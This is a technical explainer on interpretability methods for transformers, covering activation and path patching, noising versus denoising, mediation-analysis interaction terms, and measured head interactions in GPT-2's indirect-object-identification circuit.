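Zhang and Wang base their criticism of local corrections on MLP neurons, where a neuron's own curvature was nearly uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network. They left the method of Kramár and colleagues out of the comparison because it works with different components. Since that method recomputes the softmax exactly, the criticism seems weak for keys and queries. The criticism fits the previous-token head better, because the problematic softmax is downstream of that head.

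Other corrections don't need second derivatives. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over inputs between the two prompts, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes as a remedy for locally flat surfaces. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) runs activation patching on a small sample of components and uses the resulting errors to adjust the remaining estimates. With many prompts for one task, this method can also estimate each component's recurring error.

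### The sign of an interaction depends on the measure

In the earlier example, the query and the key each had a composed part. The score was 9 with both parts, 3 with either one removed and 1 with both removed. Removing either part alone lowers the score by 6, so the separate losses add up to 12, which is more than the loss of 8 from removing both. The table makes the same comparison for other quantities, with nine competing positions that each have a score of 0.

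| Quantity | Intact | One part removed | Both removed | Separate losses added | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Ratio to one competitor's weight | 8,103 | 20.1 | 2.7 | 16,166 | 8,100 |
| Attention weight | 0.999 | 0.691 | 0.232 | 0.617 | 0.767 |
| Logarithm of the weight | −0.001 | −0.370 | −1.461 | 0.738 | 1.460 |

Removing both parts lowers the attention weight by more than the two separate removals combined, the reverse of the result for scores. Removing either part alone leaves a score of 3, which is still above the midpoint of 2.2, so most of the attention stays. Removing the other part as well takes the score below the midpoint. On the logarithmic scale, the joint loss is about twice the sum of the separate losses.

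The weights also depend on the number of competitors. With 999 positions at score 0 instead of nine, the midpoint moves up to 6.9, and the three weights become 0.890, 0.020 and 0.003. Removing either part alone now eliminates nearly all the attention. The separate losses add up to 1.74, which is more than the joint loss of 0.89, so the difference again has the same sign as it does for scores. The same two parts could therefore look like backups for each other in a short text and like joint requirements in a long one.

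A model's logits go through another softmax to become probabilities, so measuring a probability instead of a logit can change an interaction in the same way. Kramár and colleagues measured log probabilities. They note that the difference between two logits, another common measure, is linear in the final logits, which might make gradient estimates look better.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found joint losses larger than the sum of separate ones in trained models. Their explanation is that a head often attends to several positions with similar values. If two positions each have half of the attention and the same value vector, deleting either score moves the attention to the other position and leaves the output unchanged. Deleting both changes it. The gradient shows the same thing:

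∂z/∂s_j = A_j Σ_k A_k (g_j − g_k),

where z is a logit and g_k is the change in that logit per unit of attention on k. The gradient vanishes when the other weights are tiny, which is saturation, but also when the attended positions all have the same g.

Edin and colleagues found such groups of positions in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, deleting the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. Because they selected cases with nearly equal values of g, the result shows that this kind of redundancy is common, but it doesn't show that any two scores interact this way.

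Edin and colleagues' correction uses a flatter softmax in the backward pass to approximate the effect of changing several scores at once. When two positions are redundant, it gives credit to both. Kramár and colleagues instead aim to estimate the effect of changing one component, which is close to zero in this case. Edin and colleagues accept that their method assumes a change upstream would alter all the scores involved, and that the joint effect is the right one only if this is true.

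How well the method works depends on which effect one wants to estimate. It averaged 2.13 on a benchmark measure of how well circuits preserve a model's behaviour, compared with 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching between pairs of components. But Zhang and Wang, who measured the effects of single heads, found it less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The benchmark result is limited evidence about the softmax change, because the method also changes two other parts of the backward pass. When Edin and colleagues removed the changes one at a time in a related test on input tokens, removing the softmax change usually made the least difference.

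## What an intervention on one path measures

The geneticist Sewall Wright developed path analysis around 1920 to work out how strongly one quantity affects another along each of several paths. In a linear system, every link between two quantities has a fixed coefficient, so coefficients multiply along a path and the resulting effects add across paths. Suppose raising X by 1 directly raises Z by 2 and Y by 1, and raising Z by 1 raises Y by 3. Raising X by 1 then raises Y by 2 × 3 = 6 through Z and by 1 directly, for a total of 7.

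We can measure the effect of the path through Z in two ways. We can let Z rise by 2 while holding Y's direct input from X at its old value, which raises Y by 6. Or we can raise X everywhere, which raises Y by 7, and then put Z back, which reduces the rise to 1, a difference of 6. Both methods give the same answer, so the path's effect has one value. A transformer with frozen attention patterns is also a linear system, with the patterns and weight matrices as its coefficients.

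Now let one path set an attention weight α and another supply the content c that this weight multiplies, so that the logit is αc. If the first path changes α by Δα and the second changes c by Δc, the logit changes by

c Δα + α Δc + Δα Δc.

While c is fixed, α has a fixed coefficient, and we can still multiply along its path. But adding the separate paths' effects does not give the total effect, because the last term requires both changes and belongs to neither path alone. In the worked induction example, this term is 0.878 × 5 = 4.39, which is the interaction effect found there.

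### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis deals with systems in which paths interact. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, because the drug causes headaches. The drug cures this patient only when taken with aspirin.

Here a means treatment with the drug, a′ means no treatment, and M is aspirin intake, the mediator. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when the patient takes the drug but has the aspirin intake they would have had without the drug. In the last column below, 1 is a cure and 0 is no change.

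| Effect | Definition | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 1 |
| Controlled direct | Y(a, m) − Y(a′, m), for an intake m that the experimenter chooses | 1 with aspirin, 0 without |
| Natural direct | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 0 |
| Natural indirect | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 0 |

Neither the drug nor aspirin does anything alone, so both natural effects are zero although the total effect is a cure. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug is useless without a protein that it activates. The paper notes that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but not in general.

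Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment. For this patient, the reverse indirect effect is the effect of keeping the drug but taking away the aspirin, which undoes the cure. The natural direct effect is 0 and the reverse indirect effect is −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

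The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave the missing part a name. His decomposition, as *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets it out, has four components: a controlled direct effect, a pure indirect effect and two kinds of interaction. The one that matters here is the mediated interaction,

Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

For the aspirin patient this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, the whole of the total effect. When treatment and mediator are both either present or absent, *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* writes it as a product,

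(Y_11 − Y_10 − Y_01 + Y_00)(M_1 − M_0),

where the first index stands for the treatment and the second for the mediator. So a mediated interaction requires that the two causes do something together that they don't do separately, and also that the treatment changes the mediator. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, observe that statisticians often consider it a nuisance, and argue that it can be clinically informative.

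### A variable that needs two values at once

Pearl also defined the effect through any chosen set of paths. Each variable receives new values from its inputs on those paths and old values from its other inputs, and the path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome. Pearl left open which of these effects researchers can work out from data.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered this in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* with the example of AZT, an AIDS drug. In their model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics, and headaches, which are treated with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not. Suppose we want the effect of AZT on survival with the antibiotics as they would have been without AZT. Pneumonia then has to take its value under AZT where it affects survival directly, and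 its value without AZT where it determines the antibiotics. No experiment on patients can recover this effect. The corresponding effect for painkillers can be recovered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so never need two values.

A variable like pneumonia here is called a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their testimony. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the underlying rule that an effect is identifiable only if each link from the treatment can keep a single treatment value.

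*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies a graph that also describes a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer. An exposure affects an outcome along four paths: directly, through a variable Z, through a mediator M, and through Z and then M. For the transformer, the exposure is the tokens, Z is the first-layer head, M is the second-layer head and the outcome is a logit. The paper switches the exposure back to its old value along one path at a time, so the four effects add up to the total effect. But after the second switch, Z has its old value where it acts on the outcome and its new value where it acts on M. The effects through Z alone and through Z and then M therefore cannot be estimated without stronger assumptions.

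Pearl points out that measuring a natural direct effect would require testing the same patients twice, with and without treatment. This obstacle is less serious for a transformer, because we can run it twice, save every activation and supply the two versions of Z's output to different places. We can then compute the effect exactly, but the interaction remains, since the effect of supplying one version to one place can depend on which version went elsewhere.

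### Noising, denoising and the bypass

Every head in a transformer has a bypass, because the vectors it reads also continue past it in the residual stream, and the other heads in its layer read them too. Later layers combine the head's output with the information that bypassed it. For the previous-token head in the induction circuit, the bypass includes the embedding of the second A, from which the induction head computes its query.

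Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out what this means for activation patching. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, M the output of one component and Y a measure such as a logit. Two ordinary runs and two patched runs give four numbers:

- Y(a), the clean run
- Y(a′), the corrupted run
- Y(a, M(a′)), the clean run with the component's corrupted output (noising)
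- Y(a′, M(a)), the corrupted run with the component's clean output (denoising)

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect,

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′),

which is the path-specific effect with the bypass held at its corrupted values. Noising measures

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = PIE + INT,

where INT is VanderWeele's mediated interaction, now between the component and its bypass:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

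The equation follows by cancelling terms. The effect that bypasses the component is the pure direct effect (PDE), the output of the noising run minus that of the corrupted run. The PDE, PIE and INT add up to the total effect.

The names are confusing because Pearl's natural indirect effect is the PIE here. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland called the corresponding direct effect "pure" in 1992, and Pearl later renamed it "natural". Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele in using NIE for the version that noising measures, as does the rest of this discussion.

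INT is easiest to understand as NIE − PIE, the change in the component's effect when the bypass goes from corrupted to clean.

### When the interaction is zero

Write δ_M for the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B for the change in what bypasses it, and Ψ for the function that later layers compute from the residual stream. The four runs place the stream at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

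INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the average over this parallelogram of the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ. To see why, take the component's effect as the integral of a slope along δ_M. INT is the difference between two such integrals, one with the bypass clean and one with it corrupted, and the difference in slope is itself an integral of second derivatives along δ_B. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ max‖∇²Ψ‖,

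with the maximum taken over the same parallelogram. The interaction can be large only if both changes are large or the later computation is strongly curved.

INT is zero if the component or its bypass does not change between the prompts. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes on Y add, as they do when the later computation is linear. In attention-only models without normalisation, this happens in two cases. If all four runs use the same frozen attention patterns, no head interacts with its bypass. If Y is a logit, a last-layer head does not interact with its bypass even when nothing is frozen, because only the unembedding follows it. In the induction example, noising and denoising the induction head's output therefore give the same answer, but noising and denoising the previous-token head's output can give different answers.

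Transformers compiled from programs come close to the additive case. Tracr, a tool that turns small programs into transformer weights, stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 Tracr programs from a repository for evaluating circuit-finding methods. In 99 of them, the interaction stayed below 10⁻⁵ for every component and pair of prompts. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Recovering circuits correctly in these models therefore barely tests whether a method can handle interactions.

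The bound also explains why some studies of trained models find little interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues mention earlier work on gender bias in which noising and denoising gave nearly the same result, and they attribute this to the prompts differing by only one pronoun. But the bound depends on the distances between activations, and changing only one or two tokens can still produce a large interaction.

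### Four corruptions of one prompt

The previous-token head in the induction example shows how much depends on the corrupted prompt. The clean prompt is A B … A, on which the logit of B is 4.89. Without a match between the induction head's query and its key at B, the logit is 0.50. Let C and D be new tokens, and suppose that a match between two copies of any token also scores 6. Patching the output of the previous-token head then gives the following results:

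| Corrupted prompt | Total effect | Noising (NIE) | Denoising (PIE) | Around the head (PDE) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C B … D | 4.39 | 4.39 | 0 | 0 | 4.39 |
| C B … C | 0 | 4.39 | −4.39 | −4.39 | 8.78 |
| C B … A | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 0 | 0 |
| A B … D | 4.39 | 0 | 0 | 4.39 | 0 |

With C B … D, two different tokens replace the two copies of A. Noising puts a record of C into the key at B while the query is still for A, so they no longer match. Denoising puts a record of A into the key, but the query is now for D, so they still don't match, and the whole effect is an interaction between the key and the query.

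In the corrupted prompt C B … C, C replaces both copies of A, so induction works as well as before and the total effect is zero. Noising still breaks the match, but denoising breaks it too, because it puts a record of A where the query matches C. Restoring the head's clean output therefore lowers the logit by 4.39, although the model depends on that output in the clean prompt.

The prompt C B … A changes only the first A. The query matches A in all four runs, so only the record in the key affects the outcome, and noising and denoising agree. The bypass also changes because the first token's embedding is different, but nothing in the example depends on that embedding. In A B … D, only the query changes. The previous-token head writes the same thing at B in both runs, so patching its output has no effect.

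The interaction is already present in the attention score, which is the dot product of a query from the bypass and a key from the head, so its INT is the change in the query times the change in the key. For C B … D this is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, and for C B … C it is 6 − 0 − 0 + 6 = 12. The softmax and the copying step turn these into 4.39 and 8.78.

Noising gives 4.39 in each of the first three rows because it breaks the same match on the same clean prompt each time. This makes it look more stable than denoising, but it doesn't show that the head's effect would be zero or negative against another background. We also can't treat one prompt as the correct choice, because each tests something different. C B … A isolates how the first A reaches the key, while C B … C tests what carries the identity of the matched token.

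Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, prompted GPT-2 with "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number, and the model continued with a number 88.1 per cent of the time. Adding noise to the input of one attention head lowered this to 82.5 per cent, but replacing that input with one from a prompt containing a different number lowered it only to 88.0. They speculate that the head helps to recognise that the earlier token is a number. If so, comparing two prompts that both contain numbers cannot detect the head's function.

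### Path patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output for everything that follows, while path patching replaces it only where it enters a chosen later component. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains the difference with a node A that affects B both directly and through C. Changing A measures its total effect on B, while changing only the value that passes directly from A to B measures its direct effect. The paper calls the total effect the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is true only when the two do not interact.

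To patch the connection between two attention heads, one proceeds roughly like this:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. In the clean run, take the vectors that enter the later head. Subtract the earlier head's clean output and add its corrupted output, in the queries, the keys or the values only.
3. Compute the later head's output from these altered inputs, keeping the other heads between the two at their clean values.
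4. Put that output into the clean run, let the later layers respond, and measure the change in the logits.

For the previous-token head and the induction head, with C B … D as the corrupted prompt, patching the keys has an effect of 4.39, while patching the queries or the values has none. Patching them separately identifies K-composition as the connection, which patching the whole output does not. When both queries and keys depend on earlier heads, the separate effects need not add up. In the earlier example with a score of 9, removing the composed part of either the query or the key lowers the score by 6, but removing both lowers it by 8.

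Patching the values leaves the later head's attention pattern unchanged, so the effect is linear in the replaced content, though its size still depends on the pattern. Replacing B's value vector with one that contributes nothing worsens the result by 4.89 on a prompt where the query and key match, but by only 0.50 on a prompt where they don't.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend path patching to any set of paths. They rewrite the computation so that each path has its own copy of the input. Let f_0 and f_1 stand for the first and second attention layers of a two-layer model. The expanded function is

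f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.

The expanded function equals the original model when all four inputs are the same. One can then give the clean prompt to the paths in the hypothesis and another prompt to the rest. Neither layer has to be linear, so this works even when attention patterns are recomputed and the model can't be written as a sum over paths. Although each path has its own input, x_3 and x_2 both enter f_1, so the effect of changing one can depend on the other.

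This is a computational version of Pearl's path-specific effects. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) writes the effect of A on Y through a second mediator M_2 alone, in a graph where a first mediator M_1 also affects M_2, as

Y(M_2(M_1(0), 1), M_1(0), 0) − Y(M_2(M_1(0), 0), M_1(0), 0),

averaged over people. M_1 keeps its old value everywhere, and only M_2's direct input from the treatment changes. For a two-layer transformer, this would mean giving the second-layer head the new embeddings but the old first-layer outputs.

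Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to study induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They tested the simple account, in which queries and values come from the embeddings and keys come from the previous-token head. They ran the paths outside the hypothesis on an unrelated text and measured the absolute change in loss at each token. The table gives the share of the induction heads' effect that each hypothesis explains. The products are calculated from the three separate shares.

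| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All together | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% | 17% |
| Other first-layer heads also count, but only for the token that the account needs | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% | 35% |

The second hypothesis helped with values and queries but hardly with keys, which suggested that the keys need information from further back. Letting the queries and keys use the last three tokens brought the joint figure to 55.2 per cent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that one of the two heads also copies tokens just because they appeared earlier, without a match, which they call "parroting". Adding the paths that let this head's keys use the token it would copy raised the figure to 73.5 per cent.

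In Redwood Research's causal scrubbing tests on a similar model, the joint result was close to the product of the separate ones. Here it is clearly higher, so such percentages can't always be combined by multiplying. The difference in measures could account for this. The causal scrubbing tests compared average losses on tokens where induction tends to help, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues counted every change on every token, whether it made the prediction better or worse. For example, one text contains "Newport Folk" and later "Newport Jazz". Weakening the induction heads improves the prediction of "Jazz", because the intact model predicts "Folk". In an average, this improvement could offset a worse prediction elsewhere.

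Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress that their score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient. If several identical components determine an output by majority vote, any set that contains a majority explains the behaviour fully, so adding the others does not improve the score.

### AND, OR and other combinations

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between noising and denoising using logic gates. In an AND gate, a component C produces the right output only if both A and B have their clean values. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising either one alone does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. In an OR gate, one clean input is enough, so denoising identifies both components and noising either one alone identifies neither.

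Their example of an AND gate is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. When random words replace both tokens, noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings, while denoising finds only the neuron. With path patching, restoring two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore the behaviour. Preserving the behaviour when everything else is noised requires keeping three paths clean: those two and the path from the head to the neuron. Restoring needs only a cross-section of the circuit because the model recomputes everything after it from clean inputs.

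If the output is 1 when the behaviour works and 0 when it doesn't, we can express gates directly in terms of the quantities above. A is the component we patch, and B is part of its bypass.

| Output is 1 when | Noising A | Denoising A | INT | Induction example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are clean (AND) | 1 | 0 | 1 | C B … D |
| At least one is clean (OR) | 0 | 1 | −1 | – |
| Both are clean or both are corrupted | 1 | −1 | 2 | C B … C |
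| A is clean | 1 | 1 | 0 | C B … A |

The induction circuit has the same weights in every row where it appears. They compute whether two tokens are equal, which looks like an AND gate only if the corrupted prompt contains two different tokens. "AND" therefore describes a circuit together with a pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend something close to this reading when they suggest corrupting "Nobel" and "Peace" separately to find out which component depends on which word.

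When researchers patch several components at once, further interactions appear. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of noising a set of components equals the sum of the separate effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more. For a pair, the interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects. In the worked induction case, the interaction between the previous-token head and the copying term is 4.89 − 9.28 = −4.39, which is negative because either part contributes less once the other is gone. A two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has almost 16.8 million such subsets of its 24 heads, and a large model has too many to measure.

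This affects searches that test one component at a time. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic form of path patching that starts from the logits, noises the connection from each attention head separately and keeps the heads whose effects stand out. Those heads become the new receivers, and the search moves to earlier layers. If two heads are redundant, like the inputs to an OR gate, noising either one alone changes little, so the search could discard both and never examine the heads that feed them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found interactions in GPT-2 large enough that noising and denoising ranked the heads quite differently.

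### Does a path have an effect of its own?

Andersen and colleagues write that path patching "explicitly isolates these causal pathways". This accurately describes the intervention, which changes only one connection. It is less accurate if it means that the measured effect doesn't depend on the rest of the model. In the examples above, the path from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys has effects of 4.39, 0 and −4.39, with the same weights and the same kind of replacement.

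PIE depends on the corrupted values of the bypass, although Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe it as the effect that flows exclusively through a component. Denoising therefore doesn't isolate the component's own effect any better than noising does. If we exchange the names "clean" and "corrupted", the old noising experiment becomes the new denoising experiment with its sign reversed, while INT stays the same. Whichever experiment we call pure, the other one contains the interaction. This is Pearl's relation between an effect and the reverse change, applied to one component.

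A path effect that depends on its context is still a causal effect, not an artefact of the method. Pearl's patient is cured if the drug is added to aspirin but not if the drug is given alone, and both statements describe the result of a definite intervention. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. Alcohol has no single effect in that case, but a doctor who knows a patient's age could still use the result for that age group.

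A path has one effect of its own when that effect does not vary with the background. This holds when attention patterns are frozen, and for the effect of a last-layer head's output on the logits in a model without normalisation. For earlier heads it has to be tested, and a single pair of prompts is weak evidence because INT can be zero for one pair and large for another, as it is for C B … A and C B … C. To let others interpret a result, a report should therefore state both prompts, which of them supplies the background, whether the patch enters the queries, keys or values, and whether later attention patterns can change in response.

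## Measured interactions between attention heads

Most measurements of how attention heads interact come from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Adhikari's puzzle with inputs like "John Mary John" is a simplified version of this task.

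Kevin Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), worked out which heads in GPT-2 small perform it. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Attend to the position just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
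| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over some of the copying when the name movers are missing |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push the output towards the wrong name |

The S stands for "subject", the repeated name. A chain this long can contain every kind of composition. But GPT-2 also has MLPs and normalisation, so two heads can interact without either changing the other's queries or keys.

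### Removing composition from queries, keys and values

A second model that Adhikari trained on the puzzle avoids these complications. It has two layers with one head each and no MLPs or normalisation, so only the second head can respond when the first head's output changes. Adhikari subtracted that output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values, one at a time.

| First head's output removed from | Drop in accuracy |
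|---|---|
| Queries | about 100 points |
| Values | about 93 points |
| Keys | about 27 points |

These drops correspond to roughly 60, 56 and 16 of the 60 possible inputs. Q- and V-composition are therefore necessary for nearly every input, and K-composition for about a quarter. The paper's abstract says that the model composes information "primarily through query-key interactions", but the ablations suggest that it does so mainly through queries and values. The result for values also differs from that of Elhage and colleagues, who found that virtual heads had little effect in their two-layer language model.

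The three drops add up to 220 points, but accuracy can't fall by more than 100, so the separate effects overlap by at least 120 points. Overlap is expected when a prediction needs several of these inputs at once.

The near-zero accuracy for queries is worse than guessing among the six names. Without the composed part of its query, the second head seems to lead the model systematically to wrong answers. Subtracting the whole output also removes any constant part that the second head's weights adapted to during training, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from an unusual query rather than from missing information. Replacing the output with its average would help separate these two effects.

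The two-layer model didn't have to use composition. If its second head didn't use the first head's output, it could work like the one-layer model with two heads, which solves the puzzle perfectly. Adhikari suggests that training finds a solution with composition more easily. That is possible, but each head in the two-layer model also has more capacity, with eight dimensions instead of four.

### Noising and denoising every head in GPT-2 small

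Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired 1,000 IOI prompts with corrupted prompts that keep the sentence but use three different names, so no name occurs twice. For each head they measured the noising effect (NIE), the denoising effect (PIE) and the difference between them (INT), all in units of logit difference. The table shows nine of the 26 circuit heads. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

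| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 |
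| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

The early heads behave like the previous-token head in the worked example with the corrupted prompt C B … D. Corrupting L4H11 in the clean run causes a drop of 0.451, but restoring its clean output in the corrupted run recovers almost nothing, because that run has no repeated name for later heads to use. Eight of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads have a PIE within 0.02 of zero. The exception is L0H1, a duplicate-token head with a PIE of −0.142 and an INT of +0.322.

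The interaction is negative for the name movers. Restoring L9H9 in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. Corrupting L9H6 in the clean run improves the result.

These differences determine which heads a search would find if it ranked all 144 heads and kept the top 26. Ranking by NIE keeps all nine early heads, but L9H9 drops to twelfth place and L9H6 to 142nd. Ranking by PIE puts the three name movers first and leaves out eight of the nine early heads.

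Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the name movers' pattern as backup compensation. This is plausible, but INT alone can't establish it. Replacing L9H9's output also changes the input to the negative name movers, the later MLPs and the normalisation, and INT combines all their responses.

PIE also varies a lot across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than the average for 22 of the 26 heads. With 1,000 prompts the averages are precise, but they are a much less reliable guide to what a head does on any one sentence.

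### The same comparison on other tasks

To see how often noising and denoising disagree, Vaidvanathan and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between NIE and PIE across all heads in a model. A value of 1 means the two rankings of the heads are identical.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
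| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three different names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three different names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the best to compare because they differ only in the corrupted prompt.

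Many heads have effects close to zero, and tiny differences are enough to reorder them, so a low correlation doesn't by itself show that the two measures disagree about important heads. In the IOI circuit, though, they clearly disagree about the most important heads too.

### Removing heads together

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also noised heads in pairs and in groups. The cross-interaction, xINT, is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. For two heads, it is the change in one head's effect when the other is already noised.

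Noising L8H6 alone lowers performance by 1.214, and noising L5H5 alone lowers it by 1.082, for a sum of 2.30. Their xINT is −0.503, so noising both lowers performance by about 1.79. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine early heads have a negative xINT, with values from −0.004 to −0.503. Negative values are expected when heads form a chain, because noising one head makes the others matter less.

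Two heads in a chain can have a negative xINT from V-composition alone, even if no attention pattern changes. In the earlier example of a two-layer model, h1 contributed 0.4 to a logit, h2 contributed 1.0 and the virtual head through both contributed 0.6. With frozen attention patterns, removing h1 lowers the logit by 1.0, removing h2 lowers it by 1.6 and removing both lowers it by 2.0. Their xINT is 2.0 − 2.6 = −0.6, because removing either head also removes the virtual head, so the sum of the separate effects counts its contribution twice. To find out whether an induction head affects an S-inhibition head's queries, keys or values, one has to patch each of the three separately.

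The negative name movers interact with the S-inhibition heads in the opposite direction. All eight pairs have a positive xINT, because the negative name movers do less harm when an S-inhibition head is missing. Without L8H6, L10H7's harm falls from 1.25 to 0.62, and L11H10's from 0.83 to 0.41. The S-inhibition heads may also direct the negative name movers' attention, but ablating pairs can't confirm this. L10H7's effect also depends on the name movers, and when all three are removed, it helps the model by 0.27.

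The largest interaction is between the circuit and the rest of the model:

| Heads noised | Loss of logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising every head does less damage than noising the circuit alone, as it did in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The xINT between the circuit and the other 118 heads is −2.52. Those heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is noised, so whether they help with the task depends on the state of the circuit. The experiment doesn't show that attention causes this reversal, because the MLPs keep running in all these tests and respond to the changed residual stream.

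Interactions between MLPs can also have either sign. On the greater-than task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed early MLPs in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing the MLP in layer 1 worsened performance by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 worsened it by 0.517. Removing both worsened it by 1.107, which gives an xINT of +0.216. For the MLPs in layers 0 and 2, the xINT was −0.391. MLPs have no queries or keys, so the sign of xINT is not enough to identify query or key composition.

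### Backup heads and self-repair

Self-repair occurs when later components make up for part of the damage from an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in GPT-2 small by setting the outputs of the three name movers to zero. The average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

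To test whether the backups' response caused the repair, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again but held the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.28 when the backups can respond and by about 0.85 when they can't, so the response of these eight heads offsets roughly two thirds of the drop.

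Normalisation can look like self-repair, because removing a head changes the factor that rescales all the remaining contributions. To control for this, Gong and colleagues reran the ablations with the normalisation factors fixed at their values from the intact run. The backups kept about 80 per cent of the growth in their ablation effects, so normalisation explains some of that growth but not most of it. For the other heads, the average change in ablation effect became negative.

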